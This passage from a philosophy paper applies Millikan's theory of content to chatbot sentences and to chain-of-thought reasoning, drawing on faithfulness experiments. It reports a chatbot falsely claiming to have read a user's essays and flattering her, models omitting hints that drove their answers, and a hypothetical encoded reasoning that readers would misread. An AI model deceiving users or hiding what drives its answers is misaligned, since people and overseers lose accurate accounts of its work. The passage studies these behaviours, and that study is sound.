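Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that a string of words can't be true or false unless some purpose was involved in producing it. But the purpose can belong to the designers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions. If a father and son named Samuel share an e-mail account, an automated message from their bank to "Samuel" can refer to just one of them, even if no employee was thinking of either. Wheeler says that, in Millikan's terms, a language model has a proper function that its designers intended, which is to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions.

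Wheeler offers this as an alternative to the philosopher Steffen Koch's argument that a model picks up names from its training text roughly as people pick them up from each other, and that the names still refer to the same things. Wheeler objects that training uses the text only as data about sequences of words, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of its own training, which is a weak source, although the description is broadly accurate. The comparison also omits a difference that matters to Millikan, which is that a language model, unlike someone counting "and", reproduces the words it has processed in new sentences.

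Stone and Stojnić explain why designers' intentions explain meaning better for simpler machines. An electronic sign at a station gets its meaning from its designers because they decided how the timetable data should appear on the screen. Nobody decided that a chatbot should write "23:10" in reply to this traveller. Designers can give a model the general task of telling the truth, but the history of the words, not that task, determines what any one sentence represents.

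Stone and Stojnić think ChatGPT also seems designed to keep people talking to it. If so, Wheeler would have trouble explaining why its sentences have ordinary truth conditions. On Millikan's account, though, a sentence written to hold someone's attention still has the content its words and grammar give it.

### Do chatbots and their users cooperate?

The sentence gets its content from the history of its words and forms, so the cooperation that matters most has already taken place among people who used them with each other. A practical joker who tells the traveller "The last train leaves at 23:10" doesn't cooperate with them at all, but the sentence has the same content as the chatbot's. The traveller can pass the cooperation test by belonging to the population of hearers whose responses have kept the declarative form in use.

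Whether a chatbot and its users cooperate depends on whether both gain when the users believe it. Stone and Stojnić give an example of each outcome. In 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It suggested almost a dozen, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. OpenAI presumably gained a satisfied customer. In the same year the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading every word, and praised lines she had never written. Sentences like these might keep a user talking, but the user doesn't gain by believing them.

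Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't be cooperative speakers. Cooperative speakers give proper weight to their partner's goals in a conversation and act accordingly, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a shared activity, people who receive this respect ought to return it. We don't owe it to present-day language models, so they aren't showing it to us. Almotahari concludes that they can't make assertions, which involve giving one's word, and suggests that people may learn from them in another way, perhaps as they learn from a reliable clock.

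Millikan's notion of cooperation is much less demanding. A beaver that splashes and a beaver that dives cooperate in her sense, though neither owes the other respect. So Almotahari's argument could show that the chatbot hasn't asserted anything to the traveller, while leaving the content of its sentence unchanged.

Chatbots could still change the function of their sentences in the long run. If their statements were often pleasant but seldom true, readers might still enjoy them but stop believing them. Chatbots' declaratives could then become a separate branch of the declarative form, with their own stabilizing function, while people continued to use declaratives with each other in the usual way. This hasn't happened if travellers who ask a chatbot about trains still believe the answers and go to the station.

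### Can readers' needs fix the content of activations?

The traveller reads the sentence but never encounters the activations that produced it, so they are not a consumer of those activations. They benefit if the activations match the timetable, but that doesn't make them a consumer. The digestive system likewise benefits from a desire for sugar without using the desire as a representation.

A dancing bee shows how an audience's needs could still matter. Suppose a state in the dancer's brain sets the angle of the dance. The other bees can't detect this state. Its consumer is the mechanism that moves the dancer's body. But evolution kept that mechanism because its dances led other bees to nectar, which happened when the state matched the nectar's location. The state therefore represents where the nectar is.

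In a chatbot, the output policy corresponds to the mechanism that moves the bee in Millikan's example. Readers' needs can affect the content of the policy's states only if those needs helped determine which computations training kept. Next-token training kept computations that predicted the next word in a text, even if everyone who had read that text missed their train. Training on raters' scores takes readers' judgments into account, but few raters go to a station to check an answer about trains. A travel company could make training depend more on whether answers meet readers' needs by recording whether its customers caught their trains and training a chatbot on the results.

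Suppose that the railway has moved the last train to 22:50, but most websites still give the old time. Three chatbots with different training all write "The last train leaves at 23:10":

| What training rewarded | Content of the state behind "23:10" | State | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | "23:10" is likely to come next | true | false |
| Answers that raters prefer | raters would prefer "23:10" | true, if raters trust the websites | false |
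| Answers that helped travellers catch trains | the last train leaves at 23:10 | false | false |

Travellers' needs have influenced the activations only in the third case. Even there, the model must have had some source of information about departure times, such as websites that used to be right. A traveller who misses the train tonight doesn't change the content of any state unless the failure affects later training.

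For the traveller, the chatbot's sentence represents that the last train from Ely to Cambridge that night leaves at 23:10. If it leaves at 22:50, the sentence is false, even if the network's internal state correctly represents that "23:10" was the most likely next token.

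## Written reasoning read by the model that wrote it

The traveller needs the chatbot's sentence about the last train, but the chatbot may have no further use for it. Reasoning models also write text that they use themselves. Developers train them to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 4 = 68" and "17 × 20 = 340", then add the two products and answer 408. Each of those lines is a sign with two consumers, because the model can read it in later steps and a person can read it to check the work.

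### What each reader of the lines needs

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The whiteboard stands for the model's own text. The program running the model usually stores activations from earlier positions to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text.

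Producer and consumer are easier to tell apart in written reasoning than among the layers of a network. Godfrey-Smith (2013), in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, gives notes and diaries as familiar cases of memory that someone writes and later reads. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains have this kind of memory, but a reasoning model clearly does. The computation that writes "17 × 4 = 68" is the producer, and the later computation that reads the line is the consumer.

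The addition step does its job when its sum is the answer to 17 × 24. Adding 68 and 340 gives that answer because 68 is the product of 17 and 4, and 340 is the product of 17 and 20. If training kept the habit of adding such numbers because it led to right answers, the mapping rule is

"*a* × *b* = *c*" → the product of *a* and *b* is *c*.

The model could write 78 and 330 and still get 408 because the two mistakes cancel out, but both lines would be false. The rule also covers numbers the model has never multiplied before, just as the bees' rule covers dances at new angles.

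A person who checks the calculation needs the line to give them a true belief about the product. Equations have a stabilizing function among people because they often produce such beliefs. The same mapping rule therefore applies, and the line has the same content for the person and the model.

Some readers also want to know how the model reached 408. The line "17 × 4 = 68" is only about numbers. But teachers value the practice of showing working partly because it lets them see how a pupil got an answer. If this helps explain why the practice survives, a whole worked solution represents that its writer reached the answer in that way. The solution is then false if the writer reached the answer differently, even if every line in it is true.

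The contents assigned here to single lines and whole solutions come from applying Millikan's theory to the results of the experiments that follow, which were not run to test it.

### Do later steps use the lines?

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates experiments on whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning from experiments on whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. An experimenter can test for dependence by changing "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 78" in the written reasoning. A model that relies on the line will answer 418, and a model that works from the question alone will answer 408. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses this difference to define perfect step-by-step reasoning and perfect skip-step reasoning. Without the change, both models would write the same text, so nobody could tell them apart by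 reading it.

Early experiments showed that models' answers depend on their written reasoning more in some tasks than in others. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. They also gave the model rows of dots in place of the reasoning, which didn't improve its accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain why reasoning helped.

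The study closest to the 17 × 24 example is *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, in which Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model to do long multiplication in writing and then replaced single numbers in its work. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model's result for 8493 × 7 changed from 59451 to 59471, as it should if the model had used the new digit. Versions of the model trained on working that contained only numbers and symbols did about as well as those trained on the full text, so the words between the numbers mattered little.

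Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had got right, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue:

| Problems | Model's usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers altered numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others, but difficulty still mattered most among problems altered in the same way. Altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic problems. These figures probably understate how often the model reads its own lines. If it writes "wait, that should be 68", it has read the altered number, 78, and corrected it. A model that silently recalculates after a wrong number might also have relied on the right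 one.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested whether the content of a particular written step affects the final answer. They had two Qwen3 models follow chains of facts about invented names and write down each link. They then left the written name unchanged but replaced the activations at that point with those from a run in which the model had written a different name. They counted a step as used only if the final answer changed to the one the other name implied. In the larger model, 76.9% of steps met this standard, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. Editing the text itself produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, so text editing may overstate how much a model relies on what it wrote.

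In the smaller model, the share of steps used fell from 68% for chains of two links to 30% for chains of six, so harder problems don't always make a model depend more on its text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also found that the connection between reasoning and answer weakened in grade-school mathematics. As the problems grew from 15 operations to 23, the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% to 31.6%.

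The position of a line in the reasoning also affects how much the answer depends on it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's confidence in its final answer often jumps at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ends. They then corrupted numbers in the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they corrupted a fifth of the numbers up to that sentence, and in 95% when they corrupted a fifth of the later numbers. The later lines still had some effect, since corrupting half of their numbers changed 28% of the answers.

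On easy questions, a model may write out its reasoning after it has nearly settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict two large models' answers from their activations. Near the start of the reasoning, the probes could predict answers to knowledge questions, but did much less well on graduate-level science questions. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single step changed fewer than 2% of answers to 486 medical questions. This doesn't show that the model ignored all the steps, since several may have supported the same answer.

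### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Experiments with hints test whether a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning what influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a professor's endorsement of one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates depend partly on how acknowledgment is classified, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

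People who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hints. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. In a second study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, and found that in 11.8% of them the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer.

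The lines of a calculation can be true even if the model leaves out a hint it relied on. Suppose the question about 17 × 24 comes with a note that a professor thinks the answer is 408. The model writes the two products and answers 408, but it would have given that answer whatever products it had written. The line "17 × 4 = 68" is still true, but the worked solution as a whole is false if it represents that the model got 408 by adding the products.

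A model can also use both the hint and its written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It takes cases that a hint test has classed as unfaithful, replaces the reasoning with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. On Millikan's theory, such a change is evidence that later steps consume the text, but the text still leaves out the hint, so a reader can't learn from it everything that led to the answer.

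### When a line means something else to a person

Levy and colleagues describe a program that calculates a series of numbers but adds 10 to each before writing it down. At the next step, it subtracts 10 from everything it has written, calculates the next number and adds 10 again. The program works correctly, but anyone who reads the numbers in the usual way will misunderstand them.

A reasoning model could in principle do the same with 17 × 24. It would write "17 × 4 = 78" and "17 × 20 = 350", and its addition step would subtract 10 from each number and get 408. If training had kept this code because it led to right answers, the mapping rule for the addition step would differ from the rule for people:

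| Line | Content for the addition step | Content for a person |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 4 = 78" | the product is 68 (true) | the product is 78 (false) |
| "17 × 4 = 68" | the product is 58 (false) | the product is 68 (true) |

Millikan's theory doesn't require choosing one column as the real content. The addition step and the model's way of writing adapted to each other in training, while the person reads the line by a rule people have followed for centuries.

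We have some reason to expect a model's written reasoning to have its ordinary meaning for the model. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human text may incline models to use words and numbers roughly as people do. Lanham and colleagues reworded parts of a model's reasoning and found that it performed similarly, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. But they tested a 2023 model, and when developers reward only the final answer, the reward does not require the reasoning to mean the same thing to the model as it does to people.

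People may also misjudge which lines a model relied on, even when each line has its usual meaning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from two models' reasoning and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the sentence that gave the distance. A reader who gets this wrong still learns the correct length of a sprint but misunderstands how the model produced its text, which matters if they treat the text as a record of that process.

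### Can an unused line keep its content?

Suppose the model writes "17 × 4 = 68" but no later step uses it. On Millikan's account, the line could still represent something for the model, because functions belong to types of thing, so a member of a type can have a function it never performs. For example, a sperm cell that never meets an ovum still has the function of fertilising one.

Zhu and colleagues found an unused line of this kind. When they changed a carried digit from 0 to 9 in a multiplication by 1, the model altered the next digit but then copied the original number, 7967, as its result. It had apparently learned a shortcut for multiplying by 1. The model used its carried digits in other problems, so this digit still represented, falsely, that 9 was to be carried.

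The reply works only if later steps have used lines of the same type often enough. Millikan (1993), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, writes that some functions are "very seldom performed" but must have been performed occasionally. Her example is the rumoured ability of human babies to hibernate when they fall into very cold water. Few babies have ever needed this ability, but it has a function if it saved enough of them to fix the genes for it, and none if it is only a by-product of something else.

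The model therefore doesn't have to use any minimum percentage of the lines it writes for them to have content for its later steps. Their use only has to help explain why training kept the computations that read them. If the model used its written products in only 40 of 1,000 multiplication problems in training, but would have got those 40 wrong otherwise, the rewards for them would have strengthened its tendency to read such lines. The lines in the other 960 would then have the same content. If the model would have got all 1,000 right without reading any line, these problems give the lines no content for later steps. The model might still write them because people's worked solutions contain them, and they would still be about products for a human reader.

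Whether a written line has content also depends on which lines count as the same type. After reaching 408, a model may add "Let me check: 17 × 4 = 68". If the same computations write and read both this line and the earlier one, the two lines belong to the same type, and the check keeps its content even if it changes nothing. But training may have produced a separate habit of checking, reinforced because raters liked answers that looked careful. Lines produced by that habit would have a different function and wouldn't get content from the usefulness of the earlier lines.

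Some written reasoning may never have represented, for the model, what it seems to. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the problems it accompanied. The models performed about as well as ones trained on correct reasoning. No later step in these models can have succeeded because the lines matched the problem, so the reply about types doesn't apply to them. The result also shows that better answers don't establish that each line represents what it seems to.

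Evidence from Zhu and colleagues and from Jia and Mu makes it likely that the type has been useful for ordinary arithmetic. But they tested finished models, and the function depends on what happened in training. Repeating the tests on copies saved at different stages of training would be more informative. A type could also lose its function if a model learned to multiply without written steps and further training no longer favoured reading them, just as emu wings have lost the function of flight.

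For both the model's addition step and a person checking the work, "17 × 4 = 68" represents that the product of 17 and 4 is 68. If the model instead writes "17 × 4 = 78", and the line isn't code for something else, it is false for both, even if the model ignores it and correctly answers 408.
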